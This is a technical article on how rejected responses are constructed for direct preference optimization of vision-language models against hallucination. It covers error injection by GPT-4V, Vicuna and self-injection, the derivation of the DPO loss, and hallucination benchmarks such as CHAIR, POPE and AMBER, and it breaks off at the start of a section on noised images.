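# How rejected responses are made when vision-language models are trained against hallucination

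## What a rejected response is and how training uses it

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text, such as a caption or an answer to a question about a chart. Its output can include claims that the image does not support, called hallucinations. One widespread remedy is preference optimization. Developers collect preference pairs, each made up of a better answer (the preferred response) and a worse one (the rejected response) to the same image and prompt. They then adjust the model to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. When the goal is to reduce hallucination, the rejected response is an answer that contains hallucinations. Existing datasets have plenty of descriptions good enough to serve as preferred responses but few usable wrong ones, so developers create rejected responses by various methods.

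*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the prompt asks what a flock of birds in a picture is doing. In the preferred response, the birds fly over a grassy field and some land on the ground. In the rejected response, they perch in a large tree and some take off. Both responses are fluent, and someone who cannot see the picture would find them equally plausible.

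### Object, attribute and relation errors

*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024), whose method is called POVID, gives a longer example that shows the usual kinds of hallucination together. It prints two descriptions of a photograph of two men in a small boat. In the accurate one, one man stands near the middle, the other sits and rows, and a man in a headscarf watches a television that someone has put on the boat. The rejected description gives the men fishing poles, which is an object hallucination because there are none in the photograph. It also says the standing man is sitting, which is an error about an attribute of something real. Finally, it says both men are watching the television. This is a relation hallucination, because the men and the television are in the photograph but they are not both watching it.

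Definitions of these types vary from one work to the next. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a hallucination benchmark, counts colour, shape, number and action as attributes, and uses "relation" only for whether two objects touch. Under this scheme, the second man's television-watching would be a wrong action, and so an attribute error.

A vision-language model usually joins an image encoder to a language model that its developers first trained on text alone. The language model has learned which words tend to go together, and where the evidence from the image is weak, those patterns can determine the next word and produce a hallucination. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) traced this in older captioning systems. One system described a plate of food with broccoli and a fork, although there was no fork. A model that predicted objects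 from the image alone gave bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while a model given only the preceding words predicted fork, spoon and bowl. Systems that hallucinated more tended to make errors like those of the model given only words, though misreading the image also plays a part.

Newer models showed the same pattern. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) found that roughly half of the objects hallucinated by four such models were among the ten most common objects in MSCOCO, a large collection of labelled photographs on which much of the models' training data was based.

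### The DPO loss

Most work on this problem trains with direct preference optimization, or DPO, a loss that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model (a second network that scores answers). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it for text-only models, and it carries over once the input includes a picture:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\log\sigma(z),\qquad z=\beta\,\big(\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)\big),\qquad \Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

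The symbols are these:

- $x$ is the input, here the image and the prompt together, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs over which $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average.
- $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one (the letters stand for "win" and "lose").
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the whole response $y$. It is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, the word-pieces in which the model writes.
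- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training.
- $\Delta(y)$ is therefore the amount by which training has so far raised or lowered the log-probability of $y$.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that governs how closely training ties the model to the reference.
- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

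The expression for $z$ comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older procedure in which the developer maximizes a reward $r(x,y)$ minus $\beta$ times a measure of the model's distance from the reference. The best model under that objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on $x$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice between two options, sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. Substituting this reward cancels the term in $x$ and leaves $\sigma(z)$, so minimizing the loss means maximizing the probability of the recorded preferences.

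The gradient takes three steps. For a single pair the loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$. The logistic function has derivative $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, and $1-\sigma(z)=\sigma(-z)$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to $z$ is $-\sigma(-z)$. The reference model is frozen and contributes nothing to the derivative of $z$ with respect to $\theta$, which leaves

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\,\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\Big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big).$$

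Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the preferred response up and the rejected response down, and the single factor $\beta\,\sigma(-z)$ scales both pushes. When training starts, the model equals the reference, $z$ is 0 and the weight $\sigma(-z)$ is 0.5 for every pair. As the model separates the two answers, $z$ grows and the weight falls towards 0. Rafailov and colleagues found that without such a weight the language model can degenerate. (Anyone checking this against their appendix should know that the derivation there swaps the preferred and rejected terms. The gradient in the body of the paper is the correct one.)

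An equal push on the two responses does not mean that their log-probabilities change by equal amounts. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the two gradients in the bracket. After one small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the log-probability of the preferred response changes by about $\eta\beta\sigma(-z)\,(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\cdot g_l)$ and that of the rejected response by about $-\eta\beta\sigma(-z)\,(\lVert g_l\rVert^2-g_w\cdot g_l)$. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) analyses single steps in the same way. If the gradients overlap enough that $g_w\cdot g_l>\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, the preferred response loses probability too. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that both probabilities sometimes fall, the rejected one further, and that other text may gain what they lose. This matters here because two descriptions of one image that share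 most of their words are likely to have overlapping gradients.

A second asymmetry appears in the probabilities themselves, as opposed to their logarithms. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) concludes from a theoretical analysis that DPO lowers the probability of the rejected response faster than it raises that of the preferred one. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) give a numerical example in *AdaDPO*. If the model assigns 0.10 to the preferred response and 0.02 to the rejected one, the gradient with respect to the first probability is a fifth of the gradient with respect to the second, because the derivative of $\log P$ is $1/P$. They correct for this by giving the preferred and rejected terms different coefficients. A model trained with standard DPO may therefore learn mainly what to avoid, and it learns this from the rejected response.

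### One pair in numbers

The log-probabilities in this example are invented, and $\beta=0.1$ is the default in Rafailov and colleagues' code. The reference model gives the accurate description a log-probability of −60 and the hallucinated one −50. One unrealistically large training step raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 3, so $z=0.1\times(1-(-3))=0.4$.

| Moment | $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ | $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ | $z$ | Loss | Weight $\sigma(-z)$ |
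|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | −60 | −50 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| After the step | −59 | −53 | 0.4 | 0.513 | 0.401 |
| Much later | −55 | −75 | 3.0 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

By the last row, the pair's weight is less than a tenth of its original value. Reaching that level takes a relative shift of 30 in log-probability with $\beta=0.1$, but only 6 with $\beta=0.5$.

In the middle row, the loss has dropped by a quarter, but the model still gives the hallucinated description about 400 times the probability of the accurate one ($e^{6}$, down from $e^{10}$, or about 22,000). This can happen because DPO measures change relative to the reference model. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that whenever the reference favours the rejected response strongly enough, there is a region where the loss has fallen but the model still favours that response.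 They warn that the shrinking weight makes this region hard to leave. How hard depends on $\beta$ and the initial log-probability gap. In the invented pair, the weight is still 0.27 when the two answers become equally probable, so it doesn't hinder training much. With an initial gap of 50 instead of 10, the weight at that point would be under 0.01.

The loss has no term that marks which words are false. Its gradient lowers the probability of the rejected response as a whole, and the contrast with the preferred response determines which tokens are most affected. In a minimal pair, the answers differ only in the erroneous words or sentence, so the contributions of all tokens before the first difference cancel exactly. Later tokens do not quite cancel even where the words agree, because the text before them differs. If the rejected responses are all longer, or share a style that the preferred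 ones lack, training can use that difference as a shortcut, separating the pairs without using the image.

### Rejected responses and rejected images

There are four ways to make rejected responses. Error injection edits mistakes into a correct answer, as GPT-4V did with the fishing poles in the boat. Image degradation has a model answer from a noised, cropped or otherwise damaged picture, so the model fills the gaps from language habits. Guided completion gives the model the start of a correct sentence and has it finish the sentence with weakened or replaced visual evidence. The fourth method collects errors that the model makes unprompted, using a detector, which checks whether something named in an answer is present in the image.

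Amirloo and colleagues sort published datasets another way, by where the preference comes from. Some teams rank sampled answers, some corrupt a good answer, and some correct a bad one. With correction, the rejected response is the model's own text and the preferred response is the corrected version, so the work goes into making the preferred response rather than the rejected one.

In all of these a damaged image is at most a means of getting bad text, but the image can also be the thing that training rejects. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, add such pairs to their training, following an earlier method called mDPO. They keep one accurate response $y$ and one prompt $q$, and set the original image $m$ against a distorted copy $m'$. Leaving out the sentence weights they apply, the loss for one pair is

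$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid m,q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m',q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid m',q)}\right).$$

No false sentence appears anywhere in it. Training raises the probability of the accurate text given the true image relative to its probability given the damaged one, which rewards dependence on the image and leaves particular errors alone. (The same authors argue that injected errors help little because they do not originate in the model, a point still under dispute.)

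In the plain sense, a rejected response is one of two answers to the same input. POVID's published loss departs from this because it scores the answer that the model wrote from a noised image with that same noised image, so the two answers have different inputs. Amirloo and colleagues, who follow POVID's public code, score that answer with the clean image, so both answers have the same input.

### What the benchmarks count

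Hallucination has several measures, and they do not all improve in the same direction. The oldest in common use is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced. It has an object-level and a sentence-level form, and lower is better for both:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

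The program looks for only 80 kinds of object, all from MSCOCO. It uses a list of synonyms to match words to these objects, then checks each object against the image's labels and human captions. It would miss all three errors in the boat description because fishing poles are not on the list, and a man's posture and the direction of his gaze are not objects.

What counts as a "sentence" has also changed. Captions in 2018 were one sentence long, and 7.4% to 17.7% of them contained a hallucinated object, depending on the system. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) follows what is now the usual practice, asking for a detailed description of up to 512 tokens and counting the whole text as one sentence. Zhou and colleagues report a sentence-level rate of 66.8% for LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many of these studies train, and an object-level rate of 12.7%. Length explains much of the high sentence-level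 rate. If each object mention had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a caption with three mentions would contain an error 14% of the time, and one with ten mentions 40% of the time.

The wording of the prompt also affects CHAIR scores. LLaVA, the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5, had a sentence-level score of 32.7 when Li and colleagues asked it for a short caption and 62.7 when they asked for a brief description. Comparing CHAIR scores across papers with different prompts or length limits is therefore of little use.

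Object HalBench also tests detailed descriptions. *RLHF-V* (2023), which trains on human corrections, uses it to report the share of responses with any hallucination and the share of object mentions that are hallucinated. These rates correspond to the two forms of CHAIR, and lower is better.

POPE, from Li and colleagues, asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a chair in the image, rather than requesting a free description. Half the questions name an object that is present. The other half name an absent object, chosen in one of three ways: at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the image. The last, which they call adversarial, targets the language habits that lead a model to report a fork that isn't there. Higher accuracy and F1 (which combines precision and recall) are better, but a model that answers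 yes to everything still gets an F1 of 66.7, from 50% precision and 100% recall. mPLUG-Owl, an early model in their tests, answered yes to 96% of the questions in the random setting and had an F1 of 68.06.

In MMHal-Bench, GPT-4 scores a model's answer by comparing it with a human answer and some object labels, and a higher score is better. The score can reflect errors outside any fixed list of objects, but it is only as reliable as GPT-4's judgment. *RLHF-V* kept GPT-4 as the judge of how informative an answer was but had people assess the hallucinations.

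AMBER tests models with descriptions and yes-or-no questions on 1,004 images. Its annotators labelled the objects in each image (including carpets and floors), their attributes and contact between objects. They also listed absent objects that a model might well imagine. The yes-or-no questions cover all three types of error. AMBER computes precision and recall on them with "no" as the positive class, so a model that tends to say yes scores low. On the existence questions, for example, mPLUG-Owl's F1 is 17.2. AMBER checks descriptions for objects only, using four scores. CHAIR is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, Hal is the share of responses with at least one hallucinated object, and Cog is the share of mentioned objects that are on the list of absent objects. Lower is better for these three. Cover is the share of the objects in the image that the description mentions,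 and higher is better.

Coverage matters because a model can avoid hallucinating by saying very little. Suppose an image has ten labelled objects. A description that names only three of them scores 0 on CHAIR and 30% on Cover. One that names eight objects, seven of them real, scores 12.5% and 70% and counts as a hallucinated response under Hal. Many readers would prefer the second. In Wang and colleagues' 2023 results, GPT-4V hallucinated in more of its descriptions than Qwen-VL (30.7% against 23.6%), but it covered more of the objects (67.1% against 49.4%) and a smaller share of what it mentioned was wrong (4.6% against 5.5%).

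Preference training can lower all of these description-based error rates by teaching a model to describe less of the picture, even if the model is no better at recognizing what is in it. A fall in CHAIR or Hal is evidence of better recognition only if coverage has not fallen. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study that found visually impaired people differ in how much coverage they would give up for accuracy.

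## Editing errors into a correct answer

Error injection deliberately adds an error to a correct answer about an image. A developer chooses the type of error and the false content, rewrites the answer to include it, and checks that the new claim is false of the image. The original answer becomes the preferred response and the edited copy becomes the rejected one. Because most of the text stays the same, the two answers differ in little besides the error, and the developer knows which words are wrong.

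Trusted answers are easy to get. Developers can reuse answers from the large instruction datasets built to teach models to answer questions about images, or have a strong model write new ones from labelled photographs. Some teams even use descriptions the model wrote before DPO training, mistakes included, because DPO only needs the rejected response to be worse than the preferred one.

### Choosing the false content

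A simple rule can choose a plausible absent object. It uses counts of how often each pair of objects appears together across a large set of labelled images. For a new image, it adds up each absent object's counts with the objects that are present, then picks the one with the highest total. Suppose an image shows a plate, a knife and a spoon, and their counts (invented here) are 900, 800 and 700 with a fork and 300, 100 and 90 with a candle. The rule picks the fork, by 2,400 to 490. Raw totals favour things that appear in many images, such as people, so a developer may want to divide each total by how common the candidate is overall.

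The rule is a fairly good match for the errors that models make. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, examined the hallucinated objects in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions. Of these, 25.9% were the object that most often appears with something the model had described correctly, and 67.9% were among the top five. Overall, 98% co-occurred with a correct object at least once, but that figure means less, since almost any two household objects appear together somewhere in a large collection.

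*Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-augmented Phrase-level Alignment* (Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2024) draws replacement concepts from two pools. The first holds concepts that co-occur with the true one in a large annotated image dataset, so it is limited to objects that somebody has labelled. The second holds suggestions from a language model, which extend the range to things that no label list contains.

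When an edit changes an attribute, count or relation, the new value has to exclude the old one, or the edited sentence may still be true. Changing "red" to "blue" usually works, but changing "wooden" to "brown" may not, since a wooden table can be brown. A picture with two people in it also contains one person in a loose sense, so the edited sentence should read "only one person". Relations overlap most of all, since a chair can be both next to a table and behind it.

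### One caption, six edits

Each row below makes one change to this invented caption: "A woman in a red apron is chopping two carrots at a kitchen counter. A kettle stands on the stove to her left."

| Kind of edit | Rejected text | How the edit could turn out true |
|---|---|---|
| Added object | "…A toaster stands beside the kettle." | There is a toaster that the caption left out |
| Replaced object | "A saucepan stands on the stove…" | A saucepan stands next to the kettle |
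| Attribute | "A woman in a blue apron…" | The apron has red and blue checks |
| Count | "…chopping three carrots…" | Her hand half hides a third carrot |
| Action | "…is peeling two carrots…" | A still photograph does not settle which she is doing |
| Relation | "…on the stove to her right." | She faces the camera, and the reader takes "right" as the viewer's |

The rows differ in how much the editor needs to know about the image. If the original caption is accurate and precise, any edit that contradicts it is false, so an editor can make such edits fairly safely without seeing the image. An added object, such as the toaster, contradicts nothing in the caption, so confirming that it is absent requires the image or a complete list of what is in it.

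Most edits also need a second change elsewhere. If the caption went on to mention steam rising from the kettle, the saucepan edit would have to change that sentence too. Search-and-replace handles this badly, so most teams use a language model to do the rewriting.

### GPT-4V as editor

Zhou and colleagues edited errors into the answers with GPT-4V, a proprietary vision-language model from OpenAI, which received the image along with the text. For POVID they drew 17,000 answers at random from LLaVA-Instruct, a set of 150,000 examples already used to train LLaVA, and kept the original answers as preferred responses. The sample includes captions, short factual questions and reasoning questions.

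For captions, they instructed GPT-4V to write a "highly confusing" version that kept the original's main meaning but was incorrect given the image. GPT-4V could add an object that tends to appear in such scenes but not in this one, get a number or a relation wrong, or change an attribute such as colour. They describe no later step to confirm that the new caption was incorrect.

GPT-4V produced the boat description in the previous section this way. It mentioned the invented fishing poles again in the closing sentence, which keeps the story consistent. But it changed the standing man into one who sits and fishes, and kept the original wording for his companion. One man now sits "while the other is seated", and they differ only in that one fishes and the other rows. The edit also lengthened the text from 89 words to 107. If additions outnumber deletions across a whole dataset, the model can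 learn to avoid longer responses instead of hallucinated ones.

When the question and answer were short, GPT-4V replaced the answer with one that had a wrong quantity, entity or property. When the question needed reasoning, it first rearranged the correct answer into a reason followed by a result, then wrote a second version with an error in the reason. It changed the result only if the faulty reason led to a different one. In a published example, the correct reason describes a lake at sunset, and the result is that yes, someone is standing next to water. The rejected version describes a man on an open ice field and concludes that he is standing by snow.

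Rearranging the correct answer matters because it gives both responses in a pair the same layout. If only the rejected responses had used the reason-and-result format, the model could have learned to tell the two apart by their headings. Because of the rule about results, some rejected responses reach the right conclusion from a false description of the picture. The preferred response reaches the same conclusion, so the two differ in their descriptions.

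To isolate the effect of the edited text, Zhou and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on it without the noised images that make up the rest of POVID. CHAIR, which measures invented objects in descriptions, fell from 66.8 to 39.6 at the sentence level and from 12.7 to 6.3 at the object level. The MMHal-Bench score improved from 2.42 to 2.65. The score on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a named object is present, barely changed (85.90 to 86.04). Part of the CHAIR gain could therefore come from shorter or more cautious descriptions, but the ablation has no coverage measure to check this.

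The same ablation shows gains in general ability, but its baseline figures may be wrong. Its four general-benchmark scores for untrained LLaVA-1.5 are identical to those the paper's main comparison gives for a model trained on the VLFeedback dataset. Against the main comparison's baseline, training on edited text raised LLaVA-Bench from 63.4 to 67.5 and MMBench from 63.0 to 64.7, while MM-Vet barely changed (30.5 to 30.9).

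### Replacing phrases

Sarkar and colleagues, who trained the HALVA models, changed only particular phrases and kept the sentence structure. They started from Visual Genome, a collection of 108,000 images with detailed annotations. Google's Gemini Vision Pro used both the images and the annotations to write the correct answers as one-sentence captions, short descriptions and detailed descriptions. A generative step then replaced true concepts with false ones. In their example of a skateboarder, the shirt became a dress, white became black, skateboarding became rollerblading and the skate park became a roller rink.

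These substitutes suit the scene and fit the sentence, since each is the same kind of thing as the word it replaces. The sneakers are risky because skateboarders usually wear them, though the change of colour may keep the phrase false.

They also took a small set of yes-or-no questions from an earlier dataset and made the rejected response by flipping the answer. This simple edit produces a false answer whenever the original is true, and it targets the models' tendency to say yes. LLaVA-1.5, for example, wrongly confirmed that there was a tie in a picture of a wedding cake. The finished set has 21,500 pairs.

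Because each false phrase has a known counterpart, Sarkar and colleagues could use a loss that DPO's usual data does not allow. If the rejected response has $N$ edited phrases, with $c_i$ the correct phrase and $h_i$ its false replacement, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_a=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log\frac{P(c_i)}{P(c_i)+P(h_i)},$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the phrase after the image, the prompt and all the text before it. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $P(c_i)$ turns each term into $-\log\sigma\big(\log P(c_i)-\log P(h_i)\big)$. This has the same logistic form as DPO, but it covers only the edited words and has no reference model inside it. Suppose the model gives "white shirt" a probability of 0.3 and "black dress" 0.1. The term is then $-\log 0.75$, or about 0.29.

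Because the loss leaves out the reference model, a phrase's term stays above 0.693 for as long as the false phrase is more probable than the correct one. The DPO loss, as the previous section described, can fall on a pair even though the model still gives the hallucinated answer a higher probability. Nothing in the phrase term keeps the model near its starting point, so the method adds a second term that penalizes drift from a frozen copy on a set of correct answers. The paper's argument for this design is that hallucinations occur in particular words, and a loss over the whole response spreads the correction across words that were fine.

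### The model's own language component

An outside editor may introduce errors that differ from the ones the model in training tends to make. *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization* (Pi, Han and colleagues, 2024) instead uses Vicuna, the text-only language model on which LLaVA is built, as the editor. The method, called BPO, is based on the idea that hallucinations come largely from what the language model learned before it received any images, so its own edits should expose the same bias.

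Pi and colleagues instruct Vicuna, which cannot see the picture, to "pretend that you can see the image", to change details by adding objects or altering attributes, and to keep the result common in reality. Six worked examples follow. A dog to the left of a boy becomes a cat, and three people become only one. The pair in the longest example is far from minimal. A wristwatch changes its face shape, strap colour, case metal and numeral style, and gains hands pointing towards three o'clock, although the hands are not visible according to the original description.

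The method scales well because the editor is free to run and needs no image. Pi and colleagues drew their preference data from a pool of about 168,000 responses: 57,906 captions from ShareGPT-V, 55,445 answers about text-heavy images from LLaVAR and 54,359 answers from LLaVA-Instruct. They did not filter out poor edits, which they list as a limitation.

Injecting errors seems to have improved the results. The main experiments use both injected errors and answers that LLaVA wrote from weakened images as rejected responses, while one comparison uses only the weakened-image answers. On MM-Vet, a test of general ability, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. With preference training, it scored 34.3 using only the weakened-image answers and 36.8 using both kinds. That 2.5-point difference is the closest estimate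 of what error injection contributed, but no run uses injected errors alone, and MM-Vet does not measure hallucination specifically. Pi and colleagues also found that the log-probabilities of the rejected responses fell steadily during training while those of the preferred responses stayed roughly level, which fits the theoretical argument that DPO teaches a model mainly what to avoid.

### Letting the model edit itself

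Lu and colleagues go a step further in their method, APASI, and have the model in training inject errors into its own answers. No outside model, annotation or reference answer takes part. The procedure runs as follows:

1. LLaVA-1.5 describes about 23,000 images. These descriptions, which average 5.5 sentences, become the preferred responses as they stand.
2. A program extracts the objects named in each description, merges synonyms, and builds a graph in which the weight of an edge is the number of times two objects appear together. Because the graph comes from the model's own descriptions, it records the model's associations, including false ones.
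3. The program picks about a fifth of the sentences in each description for replacement, which for a typical description means one.
4. For each chosen sentence, it looks up an object that often accompanies the objects in the remaining sentences and that the description does not mention. It places the object in one of 21 stock openings, such as "In the background, a … can be seen".
5. The model finishes the sentence without the image, from the prompt, the earlier sentences and the stock opening. The finished sentence replaces the original one.

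These steps draw on three patterns in how models hallucinate. Models tend to hallucinate objects that often appear together with those in the image, so co-occurrence determines which object to insert. They also rely on language habits, which is why the model completes the sentence without seeing the image. Finally, they tend to hallucinate late in a description, so a sentence's position determines whether to replace it. Lu and colleagues tested this last pattern by deleting one sentence at a time from LLaVA-1.5's descriptions and measuring how many still contained a hallucinated object. The rate was 51.0% with nothing deleted, 49.8% with the first sentence deleted, and 37.0% with the fifth deleted.

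They favor later sentences by giving sentence $k$ of $L$ the sampling weight $w_k=1+\frac{k-1}{L}$, and they exclude the first sentence so that the model always has some context to continue from. With five sentences, the eligible weights are 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8, so the last sentence is 1.5 times as likely to be chosen as the second, although they describe it as twice as likely as the first. This preference for late sentences is mild compared with the pattern they measured.

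Of the four projects, this one has the most informative ablation of how to inject an error. Each row below changes one feature of the procedure. The first two columns are the sentence-level and object-level CHAIR rates, and the last is AMBER's CHAIR. Lower is better in every column.

| Training data | Sentence-level | Object-level | AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-1.5) | 51.0 | 13.7 | 7.8 |
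| Full APASI procedure | 38.1 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Random absent object instead of a co-occurring one | 44.4 | 12.2 | 7.0 |
| No object supplied | 66.7 | 21.0 | 11.3 |
| Object words swapped instead of a new sentence | 49.6 | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| No weighting towards late sentences | 39.7 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Dataset answers as preferred responses | 38.1 | 9.7 | 5.9 |

Choosing a random object lowers the sentence-level hallucination rate by 6.6 points, while choosing a co-occurring one lowers it by 12.9. The position weighting has very little effect, as expected from such a mild weighting. The synonym list, which sorts words into objects, mattered more. Replacing it with a newer list that has finer categories lowered the sentence-level rate from 38.1 to 31.7.

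The last row suggests that the preferred response need not be free of errors. An error that appears in both answers largely cancels in the DPO loss, while the new sentence still distinguishes them. This makes it possible to train on unlabelled images. However, the table includes no error ranges or measure of coverage.

Replacing 60% of the sentences instead of 20% raised the sentence-level rate to 46.4, and intermediate settings mostly gave rates in between. Lu and colleagues found that with fewer replacements, the model assigned the rejected responses higher probability and had more trouble telling them from the preferred ones. They argue that the model learns more from harder pairs.

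At 10%, however, the result was much worse (49.2), and both object-level rates were higher than the untrained model's. They attribute this to rounding, which left about half of the descriptions with no replaced sentence and made those pairs useless. This cannot fully explain the result. A pair of identical answers has a DPO gradient of zero, so it should do no harm, and training on only 6,000 ordinary pairs still improved on the baseline.

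A longer version of the training repeated the cycle three times, with a fresh set of descriptions each time, and cut the share of replaced sentences from 60% to 40% to 20%. The MM-Vet score rose smoothly under this schedule, by 3.6% from the first round to the third. It fluctuated when the share stayed constant or increased from round to round.

### Cost, control and plausibility

| Work | Editor | Source of the false content | What is meant to keep the edit false |
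|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-4V, with the image | The editor's own suggestions, within three kinds of error | An instruction to the editor |
| Sarkar and colleagues | A generative step that replaces phrases | Co-occurrence counts and a language model's suggestions | A rule that the new concept must be absent from the image |
| Pi and colleagues | Vicuna, without the image | The editor's own suggestions | An instruction to change details of the answer |
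| Lu and colleagues | The model in training, without the image | Co-occurrence counts from its own descriptions | A check against the objects that the description names |

GPT-4V is probably the most expensive editor per answer, because a developer pays an outside company for each call with an image attached, and editing 17,000 answers takes 17,000 calls. For the self-injection procedure, generating the descriptions took about 80 minutes on eight older V100 graphics processors, and injecting the errors took another 80. Building the graph took 3 minutes on an ordinary processor. Training then took 360 minutes, so data construction accounted for 31.2% of the total time. Lu and colleagues argue that an outside model of fixed ability stops being useful once the model in training has caught up with it.

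Editing by rule gives the most control over the errors. The developer can set the proportions of object, count and colour errors and knows where each one is, which makes a phrase-level loss possible. Instructing a language model to make the edits gives much less control, as the wristwatch example shows. APASI falls between the two, because a rule determines the object and the sentence, and the model supplies the wording.

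There is less evidence on plausibility. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* does not include a comparison that changes only the editor. Adding POVID's 17,000 GPT-4V pairs to its 23,000 self-injected ones lowered the sentence-level hallucination rate from 38.1 to 34.9. But this also made the training set nearly three-quarters larger, and the paper found that more data helps, so the gain is weak evidence that GPT-4V's edits are themselves better.

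*Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025) provides a more direct comparison. Its method, SANTA, creates rejected captions from the model's own tendencies to hallucinate. Replacing them with captions that a GPT-4 model had edited in HALVA's way lowered scores for both objects and actions on Miradata-9k, a set of video captions. The test used a contrastive loss and video input, so the result may not hold for DPO on photographs.

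Nam and Jeong (2026) argue in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* that edited answers in general differ from what the model would write, because they are partly the editor's work. Self-injection only partly solves this problem, since a program supplies the stock opening and the object.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) keep the correct answer fixed and edit the question. They have GPT-4o-mini change an entity, attribute or relation in the user's instruction, so that training rejects the mismatched instruction. They report that the modified instructions differed in distribution from the originals, which lowered performance.

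To fix this, they compared word meanings with word2vec, an older tool that represents words as vectors, and applied matching rules. An edited instruction had to differ in meaning from the original but keep its syntax. With these checks, edited instructions gave a hallucination rate of 25.6% on MMHal-Bench, compared with 39.9% for instructions picked at random from the training set. The gap on Object HalBench was small (7.16 against 7.61 at the response level).

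### How edits go wrong

An edit meant to introduce an error can instead produce a true statement, and training then pushes the vision-language model away from it. Lu and colleagues show this with a photograph of a man holding a kite in a courtyard. When they let the blind model write a replacement sentence without giving it an absent object to mention, it wrote that the kite was flying high in the sky and drawing attention, which they judged to be correct. In their ablation, the variant without absent objects was the only one that did far worse than no training, with a sentence-level hallucination rate of 66.7 against 51.0.

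Even when the model is given an object to insert, that object may already be in the picture. APASI's rule excludes only objects that the description mentions, and coverage scores on AMBER show that descriptions leave out much of the picture. Objects that often appear alongside the named ones are more likely than random objects to be among those left out, so choosing the most plausible unmentioned object raises the chance that it is present. Checking each candidate against full image labels or with a detector would catch many such cases, but the method is meant to work without outside tools.

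An edited answer can contradict itself, as in the first worked example that Pi and colleagues give Vicuna to imitate. The original describes an old man crossing a street with cars on it. In the edited version, a woman runs towards a car and there are no cars on the street. A reader could imagine a car parked somewhere else, but the natural reading is a contradiction. An answer like that can be recognized as the worse one from the text alone, so training can reward internal consistency, which is worth having, without teaching the model anything about the image.

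Editing a correct answer can introduce errors that nobody would make. Swapping object words in the kite description produced a man "holding a car with long streamers" and "several other chair in the scene". Training on such pairs left the sentence-level hallucination rate at 49.6, almost where it began. The DPO loss helps explain this because it rewards change relative to the reference model. If the model gives a phrase a probability of one in a hundred million, training can reduce the loss by making the phrase ten times less likely, without changing the descriptions the model writes.

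This failure comes from how Lu and colleagues' variant chose words, not from phrase replacement in general. The variant chose a word that suited the scene even if it didn't fit the sentence, so "car" replaced "kite". HALVA's substitutions suit both. A man holding an umbrella with long streamers would still be odd, but a man holding a balloon would not, and a model whose training data often has balloons and kites in similar places might well write it.

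## Answers from noised, cropped or altered images

Degrading the image lets a developer produce rejected responses without choosing the errors or paying an outside editor. The model answers the usual question from a noised, cropped or recoloured copy of the image, and its guesses become the rejected response.

The difficulty is the dose. Light damage often leaves the answer correct, and heavy damage can produce a remark about the damage.

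### Noise in the pixels

POVID combines its GPT-4V edits with answers from noised images. Zhou and colleagues make the noised image with a formula from diffusion models, which are image generators that learn by removing noise:

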